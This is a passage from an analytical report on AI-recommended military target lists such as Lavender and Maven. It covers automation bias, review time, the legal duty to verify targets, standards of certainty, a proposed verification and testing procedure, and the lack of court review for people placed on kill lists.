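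Adding an explanation of the score does not reliably solve the problem either. Kahn and colleagues cite Romeo and Conti (2025), who found that the designs that best reduce automation bias make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. A reviewer who learns that a man scored highly because he often changed phones still has to find out why he changed them.

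### What careful reviewers can catch

The Pentagon usually replies to concerns about AI targeting by saying that people decide. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators "we follow the law and humans make decisions". That answer identifies who is responsible but does not show that they catch mistakes. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether a human had verified the Minab school as a target, according to *Question for Hegseth* (Common Dreams, 2026).

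A better argument for human review is that trained people with enough time and separate sources do find errors. Some of the evidence comes from Lavender. The army's manual check of the system, which produced the 10 per cent error rate, must have found dozens of mistakes. Checking only whether each target was a man would have missed most of them.

Review has also worked in individual cases. An Israeli officer recognised the exam list before anyone attacked the students on it, and the coalition in Afghanistan refused to list Mr Pink because too few human sources supported the accusation. The cadets' results add some evidence that training helps. But nobody can calculate a success rate from these examples, because the mistakes reviewers missed may never have come to light. Takhar and Minab show that experienced staff can examine a target repeatedly and still be wrong.

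An interviewee in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* said that Ukrainian forces do not allow drones to be fully autonomous because the software still makes too many mistakes and marks too many false positives. This is evidence that soldiers distrust the software, but it does not show how many of its mistakes they catch.

### The concern about speed

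Witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Speed was a main concern at the hearing, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

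Part of the problem is that reviewers have less time for each target as nominations increase. Twenty reviewers who each work ten hours a day have 12,000 minutes between them. With 100 nominations a day, they can spend two hours on each. With 1,000 they have 12 minutes, and with 10,000 they have 72 seconds. All three cases satisfy a rule that a human must approve every target.

Military lawyers have raised similar concerns. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told Lyngaas that AI was "exponentially increasing" the speed at which commanders and their staff have to make decisions. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, compared the Pentagon's approach to sprinting with scissors. He also recognised that a force may not always be able to slow down. An enemy missile launcher that is about to fire would do so before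 a two-hour review was finished.

Many targets are less urgent, however, and faster software need not shorten reviews. The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine* reports that systems such as Delta, Ukraine's digital battlefield map, have cut decision cycles from hours to under 30 minutes. Commanders can use the time saved to attack sooner, attack more targets or check each one more carefully.

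Drew Cukor estimated that an analyst with 100 minutes used to spend 97 assembling a file and three judging it. If software assembles each file in one minute, the analyst can spend 99 minutes judging one target, or still spend three minutes on each and judge 25. The choice depends on how many targets the commander asks for.

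## What must be verified before an attack, and how could it be done?

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. It does not specify how to check, and lawyers disagree about how much doubt should stop an attack.

### What the treaty requires

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a treaty of 1977 that supplements the Geneva Conventions:

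- Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct their operations only against military objectives.
- Article 50(1) defines civilians, broadly, as people who do not belong to the armed forces. Anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.
- Article 51(3) protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".
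- Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither civilian nor specially protected. They must cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

Article 52(3) adds a presumption for buildings that normally have a civilian purpose, such as houses and schools.

These presumptions only help if somebody is in doubt. The officers who approved the strike on the Minab school apparently had no doubt, because their database listed the building as military. People often start to doubt a record only when they check it, so for target lists, article 57's duty to verify is more important than the presumptions.

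"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. Quéguiner (2006), then a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, explains what this requires in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*. A state does not have to own sophisticated equipment, but it must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to it. Attackers who are in doubt must get more information, and if time passes between the decision and the attack, they must update what they have. Bombing on mere suspicion violates the principle of distinction.

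Better software therefore makes the duty to verify targets stricter. If a commander has a program that can compare a target file with recent images in minutes, he or she can hardly claim that the comparison was not feasible.

Lawyers also disagree on what attackers must verify about a person. Many states, including the United States, consider any member of an organised armed group a lawful target, apart from medical and religious staff. The ICRC limits this to members with a "continuous combat function", and regards the others as civilians unless they take a direct part in hostilities. On the ICRC's view, an analyst who has proved that a man belongs to an armed group must still check that he fights for it and isn't, for example, a cook.

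### States outside the treaty

The Protocol has 174 parties, but the United States, Israel, Iran and Pakistan are not among them. They are still bound by customary international law, the rules that states follow because they accept them as law. These rules include the principle of distinction and, according to the ICRC and many military lawyers, the duty to verify. Customary law also matters in wars between a state and an armed group, because the Protocol mainly covers wars between states.

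The presumption of civilian status is less firmly established. An international tribunal accepted it as customary law in 2004, in a case about the war in Bosnia, but experts and military manuals disagree about its scope. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) notes that NATO's 2016 doctrine recognised the presumption for objects but not for people. A leading manual on cyber warfare accepts it for people, but the experts who worked on it could not agree about objects.

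### How certain an attacker must be

When states negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, they left open how much doubt prevents an attack. Under the Dutch military manual, any uncertainty is enough to protect a person. Britain and France require substantial doubt, and add that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops.

Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point and the University of Reading, argues in Articles of War's *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (2023) that an attacker's judgement must be reasonable in the circumstances rather than meet a fixed threshold of certainty. In his view, more uncertainty is acceptable when the target is more valuable, but the attacker has to discount that value by the chance that the identification is wrong, that the weapon fails to destroy the target, and that destroying it brings no military benefit. His best argument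 is that the law already works this way elsewhere. The rule of proportionality, for example, allows more expected harm to bystanders when the military advantage is greater.

Schmitt and Schauss express their approach in formulae, though they warn against using them to calculate decisions. A much cruder version shows what is controversial about it. If p is the probability that the target is military, V the value of hitting it if so, and H the harm of hitting a civilian by mistake, then an attack is worthwhile when:

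p × V > (1 − p) × H, or p > H ÷ (H + V)

If V and H are equal, p has to be above 50 per cent. But if the commander considers the target nine times as important as the life he might take by mistake, p only has to be above 10 per cent, so he could deliberately kill a man who is probably a civilian.

Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers University, thinks this is a fatal defect. In *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012), he argues that balancing ignores the moral difference between killing a civilian and failing to stop an enemy. Whatever the military advantage, he says, the attacker must at least reasonably believe the person is a combatant. The evidence for this must clearly outweigh the evidence against it and be reliable enough to justify forming a belief at all. Above that minimum, Haque too lets the required certainty vary with the stakes. For most targeted killings of people who pose no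 immediate threat, he requires conclusive reason to believe that they are combatants.

The two positions are closer than the formula suggests. In 2016 Schmitt and two colleagues urged the Pentagon to recognise a presumption of civilian status whenever most of the evidence pointed that way, or when the officer was not fairly confident otherwise. That would rule out an attack at 10 per cent. Schmitt and Haque still disagree about whether the minimum is fixed, which matters most when a commander believes he has found an important leader. Haque's view is more persuasive for target lists, because an attack on someone on a list can usually wait while somebody checks. Schmitt's flexibility is easier to justify for a soldier under fire.

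An airstrike in Mosul in September 2015 shows what the disagreement means in practice. The American-led coalition destroyed the homes of the Razzo family and killed four people. According to the coalition's report, as Haque describes it in *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Just Security), the homes shared an access road with a building that Islamic State had used. Drones filmed the homes for 95 minutes over three days and recorded unarmed men opening a gate for cars, which the analysts interpreted as "access control".

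Haque objects that men also open gates at family homes. If that behaviour is just as likely at a house as at a headquarters, its likelihood ratio is 1, and seeing it should not change the estimated probability that the building is a headquarters. The analysts had looked for signs consistent with a military site, but the duty to verify required evidence inconsistent with a civilian one. Nothing in the report suggested that they lacked time for more surveillance. The coalition concluded that the strike was lawful. Haque disagrees but acknowledges that parts of the file remain secret.

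### What Israel's Supreme Court required in 2006

The Supreme Court of Israel set one of the strictest published standards in *The Public Committee against Torture in Israel v. The Government of Israel*, decided in December 2006. The case concerned the policy of killing people suspected of planning or carrying out attacks in Israel, the West Bank and Gaza. The judges neither approved nor banned the policy as a whole, but required the army to justify each killing separately.

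Before an attack, the army must have thoroughly verified information about the person's identity and activities. It carries a heavy burden of proof, and if in doubt, it must check carefully before attacking. It may not kill someone it could arrest at acceptable risk to its soldiers. The court also requires an independent investigation afterwards.

The court regarded members of militant groups as civilians who lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Someone who repeatedly carries out attacks does not regain that protection during short rests between them. But someone who sells food to fighters, gives them money or distributes propaganda takes only an indirect part, and the army may not target him for it.

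Spending twenty seconds confirming that a target is male would not meet this standard, because it doesn't verify who he is or what he does. The Israeli military would still have to verify that each man belonged to Hamas's military wing, even if it could lawfully attack any member in a full-scale war. It could argue for that wider category of targets on the grounds that the court was considering individual killings in territory where soldiers could sometimes make arrests.

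### Whether a probability score can establish status

The best argument for choosing targets by score is that all identification is probabilistic. An informant may lie, and a soldier may mistake a sickle for a rifle. Suppose independent tests showed that 99 per cent of the people a program marked were fighters, compared with only 80 per cent of the people informants named. An army that accepted informants' word but excluded the program would then kill more civilians. Article 57 might oblige an army to use the program, as the most effective means available.

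A score measures only resemblance, but whether a person may lawfully be attacked depends on his role or conduct. The Lieber Institute points out that face recognition has the same limitation, since a correct match establishes who someone is but not whether he is a civilian. A score also describes a group. If 90 of 100 men in a building are fighters, each man has a 90 per cent chance of being one, although nobody has learnt anything about him as an individual. Haque's requirement that evidence be reliable as well as favourable is meant to rule out attacks based on so little evidence.

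Soldiers sometimes rely legitimately on group evidence, as when they fire at a man in an enemy trench without knowing his name. So the strongest reason not to stop at the score is that article 57 requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify a target. An attacker who could still make another useful check has not done that, however accurate the program is. A score might be enough to attack a missile launcher that is about to fire from open desert, but when an army has followed a man for days or weeks, his score should only be a reason to start an inquiry.

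### American standards

The United States has often adopted policies stricter than it believes the law requires. For ground combat in Iraq and Afghanistan, its rules required "positive identification", defined as reasonable certainty that the target was legitimate. For counter-terrorism strikes outside active battlefields, President Obama's 2013 rules required "near certainty" both that the target was present and that no civilians would die. Later presidents changed this standard three times.

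| Period | Certainty about the target | Certainty that no civilians will be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2017 | Near certainty | Near certainty |
| 2017–2021 | Reasonable certainty, reportedly | Near certainty for women and children, often only reasonable certainty for men |
| 2022–January 2025 | Near certainty | Near certainty |
| Since January 2025 | Rules of 2017 restored | Rules of 2017 restored |

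*“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting*, published by Just Security, is the source for the 2017 target standard. An official review revealed the lower protection for men, as Common Dreams (2021) reported, citing The New York Times. This lower protection made a man near a target easier to kill than a woman in the same place, although article 50(1) does not distinguish between men and women.

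President Biden's 2022 rules also required near certainty that the target belonged to an approved group. President Trump rescinded them on 30 January 2025, and the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) confirms that his first-term rules have applied since. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reports that Hegseth signed a directive easing limits on commanders and broadening the range of people they could target.

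None of these standards has a published numerical threshold. Just Security notes that a strike in Somalia under the near-certainty rule reportedly caused an unexpected casualty, and that a president may waive such rules without telling the public. These standards cover counter-terrorism operations outside active war zones, so the campaign against Iran probably depended on the ordinary law of war and commanders' rules of engagement.

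The 2015 version of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, its guide for military lawyers, denied that any legal presumption of civilian status existed. *Misdirected* (Haque, 2017) argued that this version misinformed American forces about the law. Under the 2023 revision, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. They may attack despite some doubt if they decide in good faith and take feasible precautions to verify the target.

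The revision would probably not have saved the school at Minab. An intelligence database entry that lists a building as military is information indicating that it is military, so an officer could consider the presumption of civilian status overcome. Only the duty to take feasible precautions would have required someone to find out how old the entry was.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, last revised in January 2023, requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", realistic testing, and senior approval for certain autonomous weapons. Its main weakness for target lists is that a program that only recommends targets, and is not part of a weapon, can fall outside it, even if those recommendations lead to thousands of strikes. Because the directive is a departmental order, the Pentagon can also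 change it without a vote in Congress.

Modirzadeh (2025) describes a movement among military lawyers to prepare the law for "large-scale combat operations" against a powerful enemy, when commanders would have to act very fast. Its supporters accept the law of war but want to interpret it more narrowly, with more discretion for the armed forces and less outside scrutiny. They have a point about speed, because an army that spends hours checking every tank may lose. The argument is weaker for buildings that an army has had on file for ten years, because it has had time to check them.

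### The talks in Geneva

International negotiators have concentrated on autonomous weapons. A United Nations expert group spent three years on a draft text. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF, 2026) reports that the number of states in favour of using this text as the basis for negotiations rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week in March. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September.

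The conference that had to decide the next step ended on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report, states that countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The 128 parties to the weapons convention decide by consensus, so any one can block a treaty.

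Even if the Geneva talks had succeeded, the result might not have covered target lists, because the talks concerned autonomous weapons, and Lavender and Maven recommend targets to people. Those people already have a duty to verify the targets, whatever happens by 2028.

### A procedure that answers the known failures

The law doesn't prescribe a method of verification, so an armed force could design its own based on known mistakes. Before checking anything, the analyst should write down what the attack depends on: who or what the target is, which legal category it belongs to, and where it will be at the time of the strike. This would have exposed the confusion over whether the people checking Lavender's output were confirming membership of Hamas or of its military wing.

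1. Record the origin of each fact. Every entry should show who first supplied the information, when, and which later reports repeat it. An analyst can then see that three reports come from one informant, or that a watch-list entry and a high score come from the same journeys.

2. Find a second source of separate origin. If an intercepted call first drew attention to a man, the second source could be a person who knows him. Another intercept from the same phone does not count, and neither does a score calculated from it. In Takhar, where the analysts had followed the phone of the wrong man, this check would have required somebody to ask about him in Kabul.

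3. Give each fact an expiry date. A building's use may stay the same for years, but a phone's location can be out of date within minutes. Once the date has passed, the software should block approval until someone has confirmed the fact again. This addresses the old record at Minab and the Gaza house that an army bombed hours after its target had left.

4. Search for contrary evidence. One analyst should have the task of arguing that the target is civilian, and should list what would be visible if that were true. For the Razzo homes, this might have meant filming early in the morning, when children leave for school. The aid worker whom American forces followed around Kabul in 2021 needed someone to look for an innocent explanation of his errands.

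5. Compare the target with no-strike lists and public records. The lists alone are not enough, because they may be out of date too. Maps, school websites and business directories can fill some of the gaps, and an army can search stored copies so that its queries do not reveal its plans. A named officer should have to resolve any conflict in writing. At Minab, by CNN's account, commanders could simply bypass the warnings.

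6. Test the whole process against deception. Before an army uses a system, and again after each update, a red team should give it false tips, planted phone links, decoys and outdated buildings. It should also put some of these files in front of the human reviewers, with safeguards so that no test file can lead to a strike. This answers the suspected false tip at Azizabad and the striped trucks in Ukraine.

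7. Keep logs that nobody can quietly alter. They should record the data and score on the screen, the threshold, the software version, how long each reviewer had the file open, and who overrode an objection. Such logs would have settled what Maven displayed about the school and how long officers spent on Lavender's targets. They do not prevent the first mistake, but they let an army find its cause and search for others like it.

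The expiry dates depend on how quickly each kind of fact changes. Suppose 2 per cent of the buildings in a database change their use each year. After seven years, 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13 per cent, will have changed. To keep that share below 1 per cent, analysts would have to check each building about every six months. If a man has a 5 per cent chance of leaving his house in any hour, they would have to check that he is still there about every 12 minutes to stay within the same 1 per cent limit.

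### What the checks cost

Nobody has published how long such a procedure takes. The estimates below are invented but reasonable for a target whose file already exists.

| Check | Staff time per target |
|---|---:|
| Origin of each fact | 10 minutes |
| Second source | 60 minutes |
| Expiry dates and new images | 15 minutes |
| Contrary evidence | 60 minutes |
| No-strike lists and public records | 15 minutes |
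| Written reasons for the log | 20 minutes |
| Total | 3 hours |

Tests against deception take weeks, but they happen before a system enters service and add no time to an individual target. The second source may also involve a long wait. Requesting a drone flight and studying the film might take an hour of staff time, but the flight itself could be days away.

Of the 13,000 targets in the first phase of the American campaign against Iran, about 9,000 were not dynamic, or roughly 237 a day over 38 days. Checking each for three hours would have taken about 710 hours of work a day, or 71 people on ten-hour shifts. That is more than three times the 20 people who could reportedly do the targeting with Maven, but a small fraction of the 2,000 who did it in 2003. Staff could also have done most of the checks on fixed sites before the war, so staff numbers are a poor excuse for skipping them.

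The 4,000 dynamic targets are harder to verify because many would be gone within three hours. Quéguiner accepts a faster analysis in such cases, based on criteria set in advance, as long as it allows real precautions. A commander could, for instance, permit quick attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as missile launchers, and only where analysts have already mapped the homes and schools, though some launchers would then escape.

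Strict verification has a different drawback when the targets are people on a list. For many of them no second source exists, so a strict procedure would leave them alive and free, and some would be fighters who later killed someone. An army that accepts this risk is doing what the presumption of civilian status requires when doubt remains, but its commanders should expect to have to defend the decision if someone they spared carries out an attack.

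### Why a clean test needs 299 cases

Even a careful procedure needs a test of how often it is wrong. Suppose a tester picks approved targets at random, establishes the truth about each one independently, and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate were 1 per cent, each case would have a 99 per cent chance of being correct, and n cases would all be correct with a probability of 0.99ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, that probability has to be at most 5 per cent:

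0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.07

The tester therefore needs 299 cases without an error. With one error the number rises to 473, and with two to 628. To claim an error rate below 0.1 per cent, the tester would need 2,995 error-free cases.

A good system can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.5 per cent, half the limit, it has a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 cases without a mistake (0.995²⁹⁹). Testers who want to give such a system a fair chance need a larger sample and a rule that allows a few errors. They must also count every attempt, because a system that is wrong 1 per cent of the time passes about one test in twenty by luck. A company that ran 14 tests on such a system would have about an even chance of getting at least one clean result to publish.

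The result applies only to the kind of target in the sample. A test on three hundred radar stations in open country would show almost nothing about how accurately the system identifies flats in a crowded city, and a new version of the software would require a new test. Even an error rate just under 1 per cent would mean almost 130 wrong targets in a campaign of 13,000.

The hardest part is establishing the truth. After a strike, the building may be rubble and the person dead, often in territory the attacker cannot enter. Relatives may hide that a man was a fighter, and an armed group may claim a dead civilian as a member or deny that a dead fighter was one. If the checkers overlook half of the mistakes, finding none in 299 cases supports only a claim that the error rate is below 2 per cent.

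According to Just Security, the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal independently investigated over 100 coalition airstrikes in northern Iraq and found that one in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Some of those civilians died near real targets, so the figure does not measure how often the coalition designated the wrong target. But many of the deaths appeared to result from flawed or outdated intelligence, which the coalition's own assessments had evidently missed.

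An army could assemble 299 independently checked cases for buildings. For people, it would need cases in which somebody outside the targeting process had established the person's role, such as those of prisoners who later had a fair trial. Those prisoners are not a random sample of the people on a list. Until an army finds a more representative sample, it cannot credibly claim that fewer than 1 per cent of the people it designates are civilians.

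## Can a listed person or a survivor have the designation reviewed?

In practice, a listed person or a survivor can almost never have the designation reviewed. Nobody is publicly known to have got their name removed from a kill list by going to court. Judges dismissed the American lawsuits without deciding whether the designation was right, and survivors who ask for an investigation or compensation depend largely on the armed force that attacked them.

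### A father's lawsuit

In August 2010 Nasser al-Aulaqi sued President Obama, the defence secretary and the director of the CIA to stop them killing his son Anwar, an American-born cleric hiding in Yemen. Newspapers had reported, citing unnamed officials, that Anwar was on the kill lists of both the CIA and the Joint Special Operations Command. His father did not deny that Anwar was linked to al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch. He asked the court to forbid the killing unless Anwar presented a concrete, specific and imminent threat that only lethal force could stop. He also asked it to order the government to disclose its criteria for targeting citizens.

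Judge John Bates of the US District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the case, *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama*, in December 2010. He held that the father had no right to sue on behalf of his son, Anwar. American law allows this only if the other person cannot come to court and the lawsuit reflects that person's wishes. Bates said that Anwar could contact lawyers over the internet or present himself peacefully at the American embassy, where the government accepted that it could not lawfully use force against him. Anwar had also never said he wanted to sue, and had publicly rejected the authority of Western courts.

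Bates also relied on the political question doctrine, under which American courts leave certain decisions to the president and Congress. He found no legal standards for judging how dangerous Anwar was or whether anything short of killing him would address the threat, and the case required him to judge both. The father's lawyers conceded that no judge could review a strike in real time, and proposed penalties or damages afterwards. Bates held that judges should not second-guess military action in hindsight either. He called this conclusion "somewhat unsettling" and acknowledged that courts had heard a claim by Americans whose cattle ranch in Honduras the US military had occupied.

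Opinio Juris' *The Hole in the Heart of Judge Bates’ Al-Aulaqi Decision* (2010) objects that the president can now escape review by keeping a listing secret, because someone who does not know they are listed has no reason to surrender or sue. A reader commented that surrender affected only who could bring the case, not the political question. That seems right, and it makes the ruling harsher, because even if Anwar had surrendered and challenged his detention, a judge who followed Bates would still have refused to review the decision to kill him.

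An American drone killed Anwar on 30 September 2011, about 20 months after the first reports that he was on a list. Two weeks later, another American strike killed his 16-year-old son. Anwar's father later sued for damages over both deaths, but Judge Rosemary Collyer dismissed that case in 2014. She thought the courts could hear it, but found that relatives had no legal right to damages from the officials responsible.

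### Two journalists

In 2017, Ahmad Zaidan, the Al Jazeera journalist whom SKYNET had scored highly, sued along with Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American reporting from Syria. Collyer also heard this case, *Zaidan v. Trump*, in the US District Court for the District of Columbia. Zaidan argued that he was probably on the kill list because SKYNET had identified him as a potential terrorist. Collyer dismissed his claim in 2018 as too speculative, according to Midpage's summary of the case. Her conclusion is understandable, since no public document connects a SKYNET score to a place on a kill list, but only the government knew whether there was a connection.

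Kareem had better evidence. In the summer of 2016 he narrowly escaped five explosions. Two hit his office. In another, a Hellfire missile fired from a drone destroyed a vehicle belonging to his team while he sat in one nearby. Collyer let part of his case continue. She would not decide whether officials had followed their own targeting policy, but thought a court could decide whether they owed an American citizen notice and a chance to respond.

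Kareem then asked whether the United States had targeted him, on what basis, and whether it had carried out the five attacks. The government replied that the answers were state secrets. In *Kareem v. Haspel* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2019), Collyer asked what constitutional right could be more essential than due process before the government takes a life. But she dismissed the case because she found no way to try it without risk of disclosing secrets, which could harm operations or help people evade capture.

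In *Kareem v. Haspel* (2021), the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case on a different ground, holding that Kareem had not plausibly shown that the attacks were American or aimed at him. Several armed forces were fighting around Idlib and Aleppo that summer, so he could have been near the attacks by chance. The Hellfire is an American missile, but allied drones also carried it, and its target could have been one of his colleagues.

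The court was right that the evidence was weak, but its test is almost impossible for someone on a secret list to pass. That person must offer plausible evidence of the designation before a judge will make the government answer questions about it, and the government holds nearly all of that evidence.

### Malik Jalal's appeal in London

A listed person may also be willing to come forward but find nobody who will hear him. Malik Jalal, a Pakistani tribal elder, visited London in April 2016 to ask for help. He belonged to a committee in North Waziristan that mediated between tribes, the government and the Taliban, and he believed this work had led the Americans to mistake him for a militant. He said he had survived four drone strikes since 2010 and that people close to the Pakistani security services had warned him he was on the kill list, but nobody has confirmed either claim.

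Jalal could not get an American visa. MPs from Britain's four largest parties asked the foreign secretary to find out from the US government whether Jalal was on a list and how he could challenge his listing. The minister Tobias Ellwood replied that Britain did not comment on intelligence matters or on other governments' actions, and that raising the case would not be appropriate (Dearden, 2016, *British Government refuses to raise case of man 'being hunted by drones'*).

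Bates had reasoned that a man who wants to assert his rights should come out of hiding. Jalal had done so in an allied capital, with the support of members of parliament. His case shows that a person who comes forward peacefully may still not get a hearing, though it does not show that the United States had designated him.

### The German court and Ramstein

Survivors have also sued in countries that help with American strikes. Two Yemenis whose relatives died in a drone strike on the village of Khashamer in 2012 sued the German government, because a relay station at the American airbase in Ramstein passed on flight-control data for drones over Yemen. According to Rešlová's *Germany, Germany’s Duty of Protection Regarding US Drone Strikes in Yemen*, a court in Münster ruled that Germany had to ensure that the Americans obeyed international law when using the base. A higher court in Leipzig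 then decided that Germany had already done enough.

The Federal Constitutional Court rejected the Yemenis' case on 15 July 2025. *Court rejects German responsibility in Yemen drone case* (Jones, 2025) reports the court's finding that Germany did not break international law by failing to monitor the strikes strictly or prevent them. However, the judges also held that Germany can have a duty to protect foreigners abroad under two conditions, which the Yemenis' case did not meet. Newsday reports that these are a "sufficient connection" to German state authority and a serious danger of systematic violations of international law.

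ECCHR, the human rights group that supported the plaintiffs, criticised the court in *No responsibility, no consequences* (2025) for not sending a strong signal. The ruling still gives later plaintiffs a legal test to argue from. But the second condition is poorly suited to mistaken designations, because even several wrong names may not amount to a systematic violation. A German judge also could not inspect an American target list or remove anyone from it.

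### Lists that people can challenge

Governments do allow people to challenge some other security lists. The United Nations Security Council keeps a sanctions list of people and organisations linked to al-Qaeda and Islamic State, whose assets every country must freeze. Since 2010 an independent official, the Ombudsperson, has handled requests to be removed:

1. The Ombudsperson spends about four months collecting information from governments, some of it confidential.
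2. For about two more months, the Ombudsperson questions the petitioner and passes on the answers. An interview is often possible.
3. The Ombudsperson reports on whether there is enough information for a reasonable and credible basis for the listing today.
4. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee votes to keep it or one of them refers the case to the Security Council.

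The Ombudsperson dealt with about 90 petitions in its first decade or so, and roughly seven in ten of those decided were successful. This shows that a reviewer who can question both sides often reaches a different result from the officials who keep a list. The success rate is not an error rate for the whole list, because people with a good case are more likely to apply, and some successful petitioners had been rightly listed but had since left the group.

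European judges had pressured the Security Council to create this procedure. The Council listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets without giving him the evidence. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU measure against him because he had no chance to defend himself. The EU gave him a summary of reasons and listed him again. In 2013 the court ruled for him again because the authorities had not supported any of the allegations with evidence. It held that judges may examine secret material, and that evidence must support at least one sufficiently detailed reason for a listing.

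The American no-fly list, which stops people boarding aircraft, became easier to challenge after lawsuits. A federal judge ruled in 2014 that the old complaints procedure was unconstitutional. Since 2015, American citizens and permanent residents who have been refused boarding can find out whether they are on the list.

| | UN al-Qaeda and Islamic State list | US no-fly list since 2015 | US kill lists |
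|---|---|---|---|
| Does the person learn of the listing? | Yes, it is public | Citizens and permanent residents can, after applying | No |
| Does the person get reasons? | A summary | An unclassified summary, where possible | No |
| Who outside the listing body can review it? | The Ombudsperson | A federal court | Nobody, so far |

The sanctions list is public because banks need to know whose money to freeze, so letting a listed person challenge the designation reveals little. Secrecy is much more useful for a kill list, because a person who learns that he is on one can change his phone and move. But someone wrongly put on a kill list also loses far more, since a killing can't be reversed the way a freeze on money can.

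### The form that grounded Rahinah Ibrahim

Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, went to San Francisco airport in January 2005 to fly home. Police handcuffed and detained her because her name was on the no-fly list. Officials let her leave the next day but then revoked her visa. She sued in 2006, and the case took nearly eight years to reach trial, partly because the government kept invoking secrecy.

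Evidence at trial showed that Ibrahim was listed because an FBI agent had filled in a form incorrectly in November 2004. He was supposed to tick the lists on which she should not be placed, but he did the opposite. He did not learn of his mistake until her lawyers questioned him in September 2013. The government conceded that she was not a threat, and in January 2014 Judge William Alsup ruled for her and ordered the government to correct its records.

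Another official who read the form would have seen only a valid nomination. Alsup discovered the mistake because the agent who made it had to explain under oath what he had meant. An outside review of a kill list would need the same power to question whoever created an entry, including the engineers if software generated it.

### A court that reviews names in secret

In 2013 several senators, including Dianne Feinstein, suggested a special court for targeted killings, modeled on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Judges on that court approve wiretaps in secret after hearing only the government's side. Bates had already asked why the government needed a judge's approval to monitor an American abroad but not to kill him.

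Officials would have to show a judge the evidence before adding a name to a list. The court would meet in secret, as the surveillance court already does, and would not warn the person, so he would have no new reason to flee. Because the review would happen in advance, the judge would not have to decide in the minutes before a strike. Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's former chief lawyer, objected that year that some facts keep changing, such as whether a threat is imminent or a capture is possible. That is a good reason for commanders to make the final decision. But a person's identity and role usually change much more slowly, and a judge could review those.

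The court would have to approve both the listing of a person and any selector, such as a phone number, that a force uses to find them. In Takhar, a judge would rightly have approved the listing of Muhammad Amin, but Zabet Amanullah would still have died because the analysts mistook his phone for Amin's.

James Robertson, a former judge on the surveillance court, thought judges should refuse to rule on these designations. American courts decide disputes between parties, and here the listed person would be absent. Congress could avoid that problem by creating an independent board inside the executive branch, an option President Obama mentioned in 2013. But a president could replace the board's members more easily than judges.

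Others fear that the court would approve everything. By 2012 the surveillance court had received more than 30,000 applications and refused about a dozen. Officials may withdraw or improve bad applications before a judge rules, so that record does not prove that the judges were careless. Still, a judge who hears only one side will often miss an innocent explanation, because nobody in the room has a reason to offer it.

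### An advocate for someone who is not there

A lawyer with security clearance could offer that explanation. Britain has used special advocates since the late 1990s, mostly in immigration cases that involve secret evidence. They see the evidence and argue against the government, but once they have seen it, they normally cannot discuss the case with the person they represent.

An advocate for someone on a kill list would have even less to work with, because the advocate could not contact the listed person at all. He could not find out where that person was on a certain night or whose phone they had borrowed. But he could ask whether two reports came from the same informant, whether an ordinary job explained the person's journeys, and whether anyone else had the same name.

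To answer such questions, somebody may have to make enquiries near the target, which could alert him. Intelligence officers can reduce this risk by making the enquiries themselves, as they do for their own investigations. If the remaining risk is too great, the judge should take into account that nobody has checked the alternative explanation.

### An officer who argues for removal

The easiest proposal to implement requires no court. At fixed intervals, an officer who had no part in the nomination would argue for taking the person off the list. The listing would expire unless someone justified it with recent evidence. This review would reveal nothing to the target and could happen between operations.

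The United States already reviewed its lists internally. Officials quoted in the al-Aulaqi case said in 2010 that they reviewed them every six months and removed people whom intelligence no longer linked to terrorists. The proposal adds an officer whose job is to find reasons for removal, and an expiry date that takes effect if nobody acts.

The weakness is that the officer's career may depend on the commanders who want the target. An inspector general or another command could appoint him instead. The armed force could also report to a legislative committee how many names he challenged and how many came off the list. If no names came off for several years, the committee would have a reason to examine a sample of files.

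### A safe way to surrender or send evidence

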